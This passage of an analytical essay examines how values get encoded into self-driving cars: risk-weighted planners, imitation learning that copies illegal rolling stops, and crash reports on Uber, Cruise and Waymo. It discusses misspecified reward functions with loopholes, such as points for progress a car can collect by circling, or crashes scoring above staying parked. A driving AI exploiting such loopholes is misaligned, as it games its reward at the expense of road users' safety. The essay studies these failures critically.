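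The formula for this term in the 2022 preprint also shows how easily a value can be misstated when it is written as mathematics. *J*_B divides the total risk by the number of road users, but *J*_R, as printed, doesn't. With four road users and a discount of 50%, the rule-breaker's risk would have a weight of a quarter minus a half, which is negative. A planner that followed the formula literally would favor putting the rule-breaker in more danger. The researchers say they intended the opposite, so this is probably a notation error.

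The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The scenarios covered towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The researchers compared the ethical planner, which ran with equal weights, with a selfish planner that minimized only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left responsibility out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

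Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest under each planner. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, exposed everybody to less of it than the standard planner did. The car itself faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less under the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because a collision hurts them more.

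The accidents in the simulations mostly fitted this pattern, except that the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents, and they may be right. But the first comparison apparently relies on the same kind of risk estimate that the ethical planner was designed to minimize, so that planner was likely to do well on it. The accidents are a tougher test, and they don't establish a benefit to the people the planner was most meant to protect.

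The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) reported that the planner had run only in simulation by the time of publication and that the next step was to test it on the street in a research car called EDGAR. The researchers have shown that several moral principles fit into one working planner. Their code is public, but it comes without final values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. That leaves at least five numbers to choose, which the researchers think all road users should settle by consensus.

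### Weighing people's claims on the car

Ethical valence theory, which Katherine Evans, Nelson de Moura and others introduced in 2020, starts from what each person can demand of the car. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) explains that every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger if a collision would hurt that person more. A valence is an extra weight on the claim, based on what the public thinks matters, such as whether someone is a child or is on foot. The car uses a rule called a "profile" to decide between claims when it can't satisfy them all.

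Under one profile, the risk-averse altruist, the car protects whoever has the highest valence as long as its passenger doesn't face severe harm. On the bend with ten people on the road, this car would stay on course, because hitting the wall would probably kill its passenger. If the crash would only break the passenger's arm, the car would swerve.

In normal driving, the weights make the car keep further away from people with stronger claims, or slow down near them. If every action leads to a collision, the planner switches to comparing expected harm. For each person, it multiplies the change in speed by a constant for that type of road user, and averages over the possible outcomes. Evans and colleagues give three ways to choose an action from these estimates. A utilitarian profile minimizes the weighted sum of everyone's expected harm. An egalitarian profile adds a penalty for uneven harm.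 A contractarian profile, inspired by John Rawls, reduces the greatest expected harm as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold.

Suppose the passenger's expected harm is 0.6 if the car swerves, and a cyclist's is 0.4 if it doesn't. If both harms have equal weight, the utilitarian car hits the cyclist. If the cyclist's harm has twice the weight, it counts as 0.8, which is more than the passenger's 0.6, so the car swerves.

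The Munich planner combines its principles into a single score, whereas here someone picks one profile. Geisslinger and colleagues also exclude personal characteristics from the Munich planner, but here a valence can depend on age or gender if the public wants it to. A profile that gave children a higher valence in an unavoidable crash would probably be illegal in Germany.

The contractarian profile also conflicts with Gerdes and Thornton over traffic law. Goodall describes a drunk man who falls in front of a driverless car that has no time to brake but could cross a double line and hit an empty driverless car instead. Gerdes and Thornton suggest ranking pedestrians above vehicles and human life above traffic law, under which the car would swerve. The contractarian profile requires the car to obey the traffic code even when a collision is certain, so the car would apparently run the man over.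 Evans and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that people normally use the code to settle competing claims, and that anyone harmed by a car that broke it could fairly complain. In Goodall's case, though, that complaint would come from the owner of the empty car and would be about damage to property.

Evans and colleagues wrote three moral theories into a planner and concluded that the algorithms are "ultimately less problematic than their selection and eventual justification in the eyes of society". This is better evidence than a journalist's guess that the programming will be easy, because the group includes both philosophers and roboticists. But the profile for each theory is about a line of mathematics and, like the voting system, needs other software to describe the possible outcomes first.

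### Where the numbers come from

In the cyclist example, the 1 in 1,000,000 risk of crossing the line depends on the opposite lane being empty. Goodall points out that this will rarely be certain. The software's confidence level might be 98% or 99.99%, and engineers have to decide in advance what level is high enough.

Suppose crossing leads to a collision 1 time in 100 when the car has missed an oncoming vehicle. If the car is 99.99% confident that no vehicle is coming, the overall risk is 1 in 1,000,000, as in the table. At 98% confidence, the risk is 1 in 5,000, so the penalty for crossing is 220 points and the car should wait. A car that is overconfident about what it sees will cross anyway, even if every weight in its cost function is exactly what the public wanted.

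The Munich planner allows for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not about whether the sensors have detected them all. Gerdes and Thornton add that even if the software detects a pedestrian, it may not detect which way she is facing, which a human driver would use to guess where she will go next.

Measuring the missing probabilities from real driving will take a long time, because American drivers crash only about once every 257,000 kilometres, according to Goodall, and each kind of situation needs enough crashes of its own. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of a collision when crossing the line is below 1 in 1,000,000, a company would need about 3 million crossings without a collision, and until then it has to estimate the risk with a model.

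The penalty for a collision is just as uncertain. Goodall reports that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation recommended spending up to $9.1 million to prevent one death, and valued an hour of personal travel at $26.44. By those figures, preventing one death is worth about 1.24 billion seconds of delay. If every collision in the cyclist example killed someone, the penalty should be 1.24 billion points instead of 1 million, and the car should wait. If only 1 in 100 did, the penalty would be 12.4 million and the car should cross. Ignoring injuries, the car should wait if there is more than about 1 death per 28 collisions.

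Current injury models are probably too crude to settle such a fine-grained question. The Munich model uses mass, speed, angle and the area of impact, while Evans and colleagues use little more than a change in speed and a constant. They note that detailed data on collision severity, which they need to set their danger threshold, isn't widely available. Some of the crudeness is deliberate, because including a cyclist's age would improve injury predictions but could also lead the car to treat cyclists differently by age.

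### How much can a planner work out in time?

A planner has to finish its calculations before the situation changes. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) lists computing hardware capacity among the technical limits on driverless cars. Scoring paths alone is manageable. With 500 candidate paths, 20 road users and 30 moments in time, a planner like the Munich one has to estimate 300,000 collision risks, which a fast computer can do several times a second.

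The work grows much faster if the planner also considers how the car and other road users might respond to one another. If the car has three options at each of ten moments, it has 59,049 possible plans. If four other road users also have three options at each moment, there are about 7 × 10²³ combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than 20 million years.

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that large cases can't be solved in practice. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke examined problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and found that most are intractable because of the number of combinations, uncertainty or the strategies of other agents. It may therefore be impossible to build a machine that always does exactly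 what one of these theories requires, however good its sensors are.

Results of this kind mostly concern finding exact answers in the hardest cases. A planner that scores 500 paths over the next few seconds and takes the best of them avoids the problem, because it doesn't try to find the best possible path. Human drivers don't find the best path either. So the results are a much bigger obstacle to building a perfectly utilitarian car than to building one that drives acceptably.

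Gerdes and Thornton write that a car with a constraint against collisions would never collide if any feasible action could prevent it. When the planner approximates, this is true only if it finds that action. Suppose a child runs into the road and the only path that avoids a collision lies between two of the 500 candidates. The planner will treat a collision as unavoidable and start comparing whom to hit, even though a finer search would have found the safe path.

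## Values in cars that learn to drive

In an end-to-end system, engineers can't raise the penalty for passing close to a cyclist, because no line of code contains it. In August 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's driving software, which still needed a human supervisor. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), he said that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs or giving cyclists clearance. Version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, and Musk said that version 12 had basically none of it.

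When a car learns to drive, the room it leaves cyclists depends on which driving the engineers trained the network to copy, what they rewarded and what they corrected afterwards.

### Choosing whom to copy

Training usually starts with imitation. Engineers collect a large number *N* of moments from human driving. For each moment *i*, they have what the sensors recorded, *o*ᵢ, and the path the driver took next, *y*ᵢ. The training adjusts the numbers inside the network, *θ*, to make its average error as small as possible:

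(1/*N*) · Σ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *π*_θ(*o*ᵢ))

Here *π*_θ(*o*ᵢ) is the path the network produces, and *L* measures how far it is from the driver's path.

Cyclists don't appear in this formula. Suppose ten drivers pass the same cyclist, and five leave 1 metre while five leave 1.8. If *L* squares each error, the network does best by leaving the average, 1.4 metres, although no driver chose that distance. If the engineers remove two of the drivers who passed at 1 metre, the average rises to 1.5. They can therefore change how much weight the car gives to a cyclist's safety, deliberately or by accident, without writing anything about cyclists.

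Tesla had to make choices of this kind. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023), Musk advised its video labellers to look for high-quality driving, and by early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million clips from customers' cars. He also wanted every meeting to start with the latest figure for miles per intervention, the average distance the car drives before a human takes over. An intervention that prevents a death counts the same in that figure as one that prevents a wrong turn. The figure also misses faults that drivers share with the car, since few people take over to stop a car from doing what they would do themselves.

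Copying human drivers has technical limits too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that two paths can be equally far from the human driver's path even if one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason. Small errors also build up. A car that drifts off-centre ends up where careful drivers rarely go, so the footage contains few examples of how to recover.

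### Tesla's rolling stops

Imitation causes a different problem when most drivers share a habit that the law forbids. In October 2020, Tesla gave some customers a "rolling stop" feature, which let the car pass through a junction with stop signs on every road at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h) without stopping first. Tesla described the feature in a *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The car could roll through only if the feature was on in its settings, visibility was sufficient, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

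Someone at Tesla had therefore decided when saving a few seconds mattered more than obeying a stop sign, and had specified those conditions exactly. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then decided to disable the feature on 53,822 cars through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

Disabling the feature didn't guarantee complete stops. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because the software might not bring them to a complete stop at stop signs (Fortune, 2023). But in 2022 the engineers could at least find the feature in the code and confirm that it no longer ran.

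Version 12 had no such feature to switch off. During the demonstration, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's autopilot software team, said that only 0.5% of people in the company's data came to a complete stop at stop signs, so a network that copied them faithfully would roll through nearly every time. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted, but the car still rolled over the line at one junction.

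How people drive may not show what they think is right. Elluswamy's figure shows how common rolling stops are, but drivers who make them may still want everyone else to stop, much as survey participants wanted other people's cars to minimize casualties and their own to protect them. Footage records only what drivers do, so someone has to choose which of their habits the network shouldn't copy.

### Correcting a habit without a switch

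The simplest correction is to change the training footage. If Elluswamy's figure is right, a million clips of drivers at stop signs would include about 5,000 complete stops. Engineers could train the network on those clips alone, or count each one 199 times so that together they carry as much weight as all the others. Either way, if many of those drivers stopped because somebody was crossing, the network might learn to stop for people and keep rolling through empty junctions. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes the same kind of error in software that has seen only red apples and mistakes a green one for a pear.

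Yang and colleagues describe several ways to correct a network after imitation. In one, engineers show it pairs of paths for the same scene and mark the better path, which here is the complete stop. A common version of this method minimizes:

−log *σ*(*β* · [log(*w*/*w*₀) − log(*l*/*l*₀)])

The network assigns probability *w* to the better path and *l* to the worse path. Before the correction, these probabilities were *w*₀ and *l*₀. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls the strength of the correction.

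Suppose the network starts with a 0.5% chance of stopping and a 99.5% chance of rolling. With *β* at 1, the formula gives a penalty of 0.69. If training raises the chance of stopping to 5%, the penalty falls to 0.09, but the car still rolls through 19 out of 20 stop signs. Engineers who watched only the penalty could end the training far too early.

Another method leaves the network unchanged and adds a checker, which picks the best of several paths that the network proposes. This works only if at least one of those paths is good. If each path has an independent 0.5% chance of including a complete stop, the chance that at least one of 100 paths includes a stop is only about 39%.

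Engineers can also have a teacher, such as a stronger driving program, show what the car should have done in the situations its own driving led to. Or they can reward the network for stopping, which means defining how slowly the car must go, for how long and how close to the line. With all these methods, people still have to define what counts as stopping, even though they no longer write it into the driving code.

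A correction can also affect the rest of the car's driving, because the same network controls all of it. Engineers often penalize large departures from the original network to protect its other skills, but this can also preserve the habit they want to remove. They can't confirm the result by reading the code, so they would have to watch the car at thousands of stop signs. NHTSA has since asked Tesla about possible violations at signals, signs and lane markings in all versions of the software.

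### Rewards that favour crashing over staying parked

In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, often in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn more points. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as more flexible than imitation. A reward function assigns the points. It is a cost function with the sign reversed, so engineers still have to choose the weights, as they do for a hand-written planner.

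Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from 19 publications and developed eight checks for them. Four of the checks identify faults:

- The function rewards a way of driving instead of a result.
- It ranks two trips in an order that people would reject.
- It tolerates too much risk.
- It contains a loophole, such as points for progress that a car can collect by driving in circles.

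The other four identify warning signs. The function may leave out an outcome that matters, such as passengers' comfort, or count one twice. Its designers may have tuned it by trial and error, or published an incomplete description of the problem.

In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function favored a particular way of driving. One took off points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

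For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. They could do this for nine functions, and seven gave the crash a higher score. The function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre and, as they describe it, subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. They estimated that on a 1 km trip, arriving scored 1,003 points, crashing halfway scored 501 and staying parked scored 0.

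The other two functions ranked the trips correctly, so the researchers asked how much risk they tolerated. They looked for the success rate *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

*p* × (score for arriving) + (1 − *p*) × (score for crashing) = score for staying parked

In their illustration, arriving scores 10, crashing −10 and staying parked −5. If *p* is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and staying parked score the same when 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = −5, which gives *p* = 0.25. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked if more than one trip in four succeeds. At exactly one in four, the car completes a third of a trip for every crash. If trips are 1 km long and each failed trip ends halfway, the car travels 0.33 + 0.5, or about 0.83 km per collision.

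| Function | Crash | Stay parked | Arrive | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | −10 | −5 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

(For the crowd, the paper prints a crash score of −515.71, which leaves out the car's speed, but its final result matches the figure in the table.)

None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest, the one for crowds, would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated such a teenager would.

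These were research projects, and one was for a racing video game, so the results don't show what penalties companies use. A low penalty can also be useful early in training, because a car that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to the proper level as the car improves.

Hardly anyone thinks a car should set out on a trip that is certain to end in a crash, so the seven groups probably shared the public's view but specified it badly. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove well enough, which can hide a bad weight until conditions change. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still reported that the design of these functions received too little attention.

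Even the goal of getting the passenger there is hard to specify. Suppose one taxi service always drops people halfway, and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest. If the reward is based on the share of the route covered, both services get the same average score, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

### Learning what people prefer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that "putting in values" is a mistake, because getting them exactly right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. Russell's alternative, which Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, is for machines to learn to predict what each person would prefer and to treat those predictions as uncertain. A car built this way might leave a cyclist extra room because its prediction of how much the cyclist wants is uncertain.

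The usual objection is that someone must still decide whose preferences count. Russell replies that a machine could add up everyone's, so that a choice affecting only one group would reflect that group's preferences. He says conflicting preferences require trade-offs whoever makes the choice.

Russell's proposal could reduce the work of specifying what each person wants, but it doesn't settle how a car should treat people who want different things. Preferences conflict all the time on the road, including whenever a car passes a cyclist. Choosing to add up everyone's preferences instead of protecting the worst-off person is already a value judgment.

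It also matters whose preferences the car can learn. Yang and colleagues describe Drive My Way, a system that adapts to an individual driver's habits and spoken or written wishes, but cyclists can't give it instructions. And when software learns a reward from people's behaviour or choices, Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to check the result without already knowing the right reward.

### Should a car train for crash dilemmas?

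A training set is limited in size, so its designers also have to choose how much of it to devote to crashes that the car can't avoid. The philosophers Basl and Behrends argue in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that this choice changes what people can learn from trolley cases. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

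"Trolley optimists" want to find the right answer to a trolley case and program cars to do the same in a similar crash. Pessimists object that real crashes involve uncertainty and legal liability, which trolley cases leave out. Basl and Behrends are unconvinced, since a philosopher can easily add a switch that works 80% of the time, or a penalty for pulling it. They think the better objection comes from machine learning.

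They imagine two programmers on the same team. One wants to train the car for typical driving because unavoidable crashes are rare. The other wants many crash dilemmas in the training data because getting them right is so important. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and even lead to more crashes.

Suppose a fleet without dilemma training gets into ten crashes a year in which a car must hit either five people or one. It hits the five half the time, killing 30 people in total. With the training, it always hits the one person, but it drives slightly worse and gets into 40 of these crashes, killing 40. A programmer who learned from the trolley case to save as many lives as possible should choose the fleet without the training, even though it sometimes hits five people instead of one.

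Basl and Behrends don't claim that the actual numbers would look like this or endorse either programmer's position. If dilemma training didn't harm ordinary driving, the optimist's approach could still work. Their argument is also weaker for a car with a hand-written planner, because engineers could add an emergency rule without retraining anything. For an end-to-end system, though, deciding what the car on the bend should do includes deciding how much ordinary safety to risk for it, which requires knowing how the training works.

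### A test without an answer key

Dilemmas might still be useful for testing a car after training. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. If researchers use the Moral Machine as a benchmark, the data are its users' choices, and a system scores well by making similar ones.

LaCroix calls it a category mistake to test a car's ethics by checking whether its choices match people's answers to a survey of moral dilemmas. Philosophers use trolley cases to find out which details change people's intuitions, and then try to explain why. For example, many people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push a man off a bridge to stop it, although one person dies to save five either way. LaCroix argues that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so matching the survey shows only that a system agrees with the people who took it.

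An anti-realist could reply that if there are no moral facts, public opinion is the best thing to measure. LaCroix accepts this but says it misses the point, because researchers often present opinions as if they were moral facts. If such tests became standard, a company could call its car "ethical" for agreeing with a survey. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) prefer to discuss a system's "values", because that makes people ask whose values they are.

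LaCroix is right about what the scores measure, but "no right answer by design" is too strong, because a problem can be difficult on purpose and still have an answer. He concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if someone established that utilitarianism was correct. So far, though, people don't agree on the answers. His objection also doesn't rule out testing a car against a standard that an authority has adopted, such as Germany's ban on considering age.

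### Language models and the car on the bend

Some newer driving systems build on language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) describes one built on a model already trained on images and text. A separate module turns the model's internal representation of the scene into several driving actions at once, and another refines them. Language models can also help train a driving network. Yang and colleagues describe projects in which a model that handles images and text judges which of two paths is better, so people don't have to be paid to do it. The model's values can then affect how the car drives even if the model isn't in the car.

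In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models on up to 10,000 written crash dilemmas each. He estimated each version's preferences on nine features, such as sparing the young or the larger group, and measured their overall distance from average human preferences. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Versions that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the human average, especially among smaller models.

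A model that is closer to the average Moral Machine user isn't necessarily better. Those users favoured high-status characters, so a model that ignored status would be further from their average but closer to German law. The distance also doesn't show which features a model differs on. A model that is off by 0.1 on all nine features is as far from the average as one that is off by 0.3 on a single feature.

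Other studies looked at how models reach their answers. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that more capable models relied more on duties and rights when the two groups were the same size, and more on outcomes when one was larger. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests whether models' explanations match their answers and whether "morally irrelevant" details sway them. It counts kinship as irrelevant, though many parents would disagree. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer such dilemmas in early tests. A car on the bend doesn't have that option, because it will hit the ten people if its software does nothing.

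These answers don't show how a car would drive. The written dilemmas, like the Moral Machine's pictures, leave out perception. In a system like Reasoning-VLA, the actions also come from a separate module, so the car could stay on course even when the model writes "swerve". To find out, researchers would have to run the whole system through the bend in a simulator many times and record where it steers.

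## The argument that encoding is harder

A robotaxi passes cyclists, stop signs and school buses every day, and may never come round a bend to find ten people on the road. Some engineers therefore think the debate about crash dilemmas looks for the difficulty in the wrong place. Their argument has three premises:

1. In most driving, nobody disputes the right value.
2. Cars have failed to act on undisputed values, despite great effort by the companies that built them.
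3. Disputed crash dilemmas are rare.

The conclusion is that encoding is the harder part.

Raj Rajkumar argued from an engineer's perspective when Scientific American asked him about the 2016 survey paper by Bonnefon and colleagues. He called ethics "a popular topic with people who don't work on the technology". He accepted that a car couldn't always avoid danger, but doubted that its software would then be choosing who lives and who dies. He worried more about hackers taking over the controls. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at the same university, made a similar point in Kelkar (2016), *How will driverless cars make life-or-death decisions?* He thought life-or-death hypotheticals misdescribed the problems a driving system has to solve, but accepted that programmers make moral decisions when they choose algorithms.

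Kolter's concession matters because someone chose to make the car always brake in its own lane, and that choice affects who gets hurt even though the car doesn't choose a victim.

### How much of driving is undisputed?

The first premise is true of most moments on the road, because the same action is usually safe, legal and quick. People agree less often when values conflict, and such conflicts also occur in ordinary driving. The specialists who watched the video of a cyclist beside a double line agreed that safety mattered but disagreed about what it required.

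Even Brad Templeton, a strong supporter of the engineers' view who had consulted for Google's driverless car project, accepts this. In *Yikes*, Templeton (2016) argued that regulators should stop worrying about crash dilemmas and pay more attention to everyday ethical issues, such as roads where nobody can get around without regularly breaking the law.

Templeton supports the third premise by arguing that careful cars will rarely get into dilemmas, because they have backup brakes, know where the crosswalks are and don't take blind corners too fast. Suppose, for example, that the car on the bend can see 40 metres ahead, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It can then stop in time from about 78 km/h, or from about 57 km/h on a wet road that halves its braking. If it never exceeds those speeds there, people already standing on the road don't create a dilemma, although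 someone could still step out at the last moment.

Templeton guessed that drivers travel hundreds of billions of miles for every crash in which they can't avoid hitting someone but can choose whom to hit. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so one such crash per 300 billion miles would mean about ten a year. By comparison, about 38,000 people died on American roads in 2015. The guess could be badly wrong. He had no data and asked researchers to collect some.

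He also pointed out that crash dilemmas add to the work of encoding. A car that must never hit pedestrians doesn't need to count them, but one that must hit the smaller group does, and perhaps has to count the people inside other vehicles too, which is very hard with lidar or radar. So even if everyone agreed to save the larger number, engineers would have to build abilities that the car doesn't otherwise need.

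The third premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to. If dilemmas are rare, a company can operate for years without a good answer to them, but their rarity doesn't make the answer easier to find. The argument therefore relies mostly on the second premise, which can be tested against three well-documented incidents.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software and put an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

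The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour (72 km/h) when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from that speed in about three seconds. The car could have avoided her without hitting anyone else, so this was not a crash dilemma.

The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated her as a new object each time its classification changed and lost the record of where she had been. Without that record, it couldn't calculate that she was walking into the car's path. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

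The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator, and not to brake hard, when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for those 1.2 seconds would have reduced the car's speed by about 19 miles an hour.

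Nobody disputed the value of the pedestrian's life. The specification failed because the design left out people who cross in the wrong place, and the implementation failed because the software kept losing track of the pedestrian's path. The rule against hard braking was a different kind of mistake. Uber's engineers wanted to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, which can themselves cause crashes, so they had to weigh false alarms against real ones. People could reasonably have disputed that trade-off if Uber had asked them.

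The Tempe crash is weak evidence that encoding is hard, though, because Uber had left out available precautions. It had deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

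### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

No operator was on board in the second case. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The following month, Cruise explained in its recall report to NHTSA that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which the system was designed to move the car out of traffic. Cruise wrote that the same thing could happen again if a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

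Two values conflicted here. A car should clear the road after a minor crash, but it should stay still if someone may be underneath it. Hardly anyone would rank clearing the road first, and presumably nobody at Cruise did. The implementation failed because the software misjudged what the car had hit. The specification arguably failed too, since a safer rule would have kept the car still until the software had established where the pedestrian was. Many human drivers who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would have guessed that she was under the car.

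Cruise changed the software in all 950 of its cars. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

### Waymo and the school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped until the signals end. It is hard to think of a less controversial rule. Waymo's cars have broken it repeatedly, and the problem outlasted several attempts to fix it:

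- **August and September 2025.** Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. On 22 September, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around it near children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).
- **October 2025.** NHTSA opened an investigation on the 17th. On the 30th, Waymo decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule.
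- **November 2025.** Waymo updated its cars between the 5th and the 17th. On the 20th, Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to the company about 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after a letter from Waymo on the 5th that promised the problem was solved, although some of those cars may not have had the update yet. In one, a student was still in the road.
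- **December 2025.** Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 cars, which it had already updated. The district lent it seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the total in Austin reached 24 by mid-January.
- **January 2026.** The NTSB opened its own investigation.
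- **November 2026.** NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between two values. Its cars had long been designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. The update stopped the software from putting getting out of the way above staying stopped.

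If this account is right, nobody at Waymo decided that a bus's progress mattered more than children's safety. The feature had been harmless until engineers changed how the software predicted what others would do. That change produced the ranking, and Waymo's tests didn't catch it before release.

The account may be incomplete. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of these vehicles for about 30 years, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the cars didn't visibly stop or even slow down, so a fault that made them set off too early can't explain everything. He suspects a switch to end-to-end learning, but calls this speculation. Atlanta's schools had also recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Any that happened before the August release had another cause.

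At least one violation had a human cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five human drivers passed the same bus. The software had identified the right question, but the rest of the system, which includes the people who answer such questions, failed to act on the value.

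It is too early to call the correction a failure. NHTSA's count covers a couple of months before the update and almost a year after it. If 20 incidents had occurred in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had dropped from 10 to 3. The real totals are secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The eight months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays. At the least, a well-funded company with years of experience needed several months to get its cars to obey a rule that nobody disputes, and it may not have finished.

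### Failures of competence

Someone who thinks deciding is harder could object that these incidents have little to do with ethics. Uber's software lost track of a woman with a bicycle, much as a warehouse robot might lose track of a box. Better engineers would have prevented this without having to encode values any better.

But encoding includes perception, and excluding Uber's failure from the comparison requires assuming, as Pritchard did, that perception will be near-perfect. The objection also fits Waymo's fault poorly, because Waymo's cars apparently detected the buses they stopped for and then acted on the wrong one of two values.

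The objection does raise a good question about whether the companies found encoding hard or just didn't try hard enough. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked it to do so from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and that Waymo refused. Koopman suggests other simple measures, such as avoiding school bus stops at their scheduled times or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting off.

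In its defence, Waymo said its cars were already safer around school buses than human drivers, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Koopman's figures suggest they were less safe. Austin's cameras had caught 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 cars driven by people. Robotaxis are on the road all day, so comparing violations per car is unfair to Waymo. NHTSA's figures of 2 million miles a week and about 2,000 cars work out at 1,000 miles per car each week, perhaps four times as far as an ordinary American car. Even after dividing by four, Waymo's violation rate was about three times that of human drivers.

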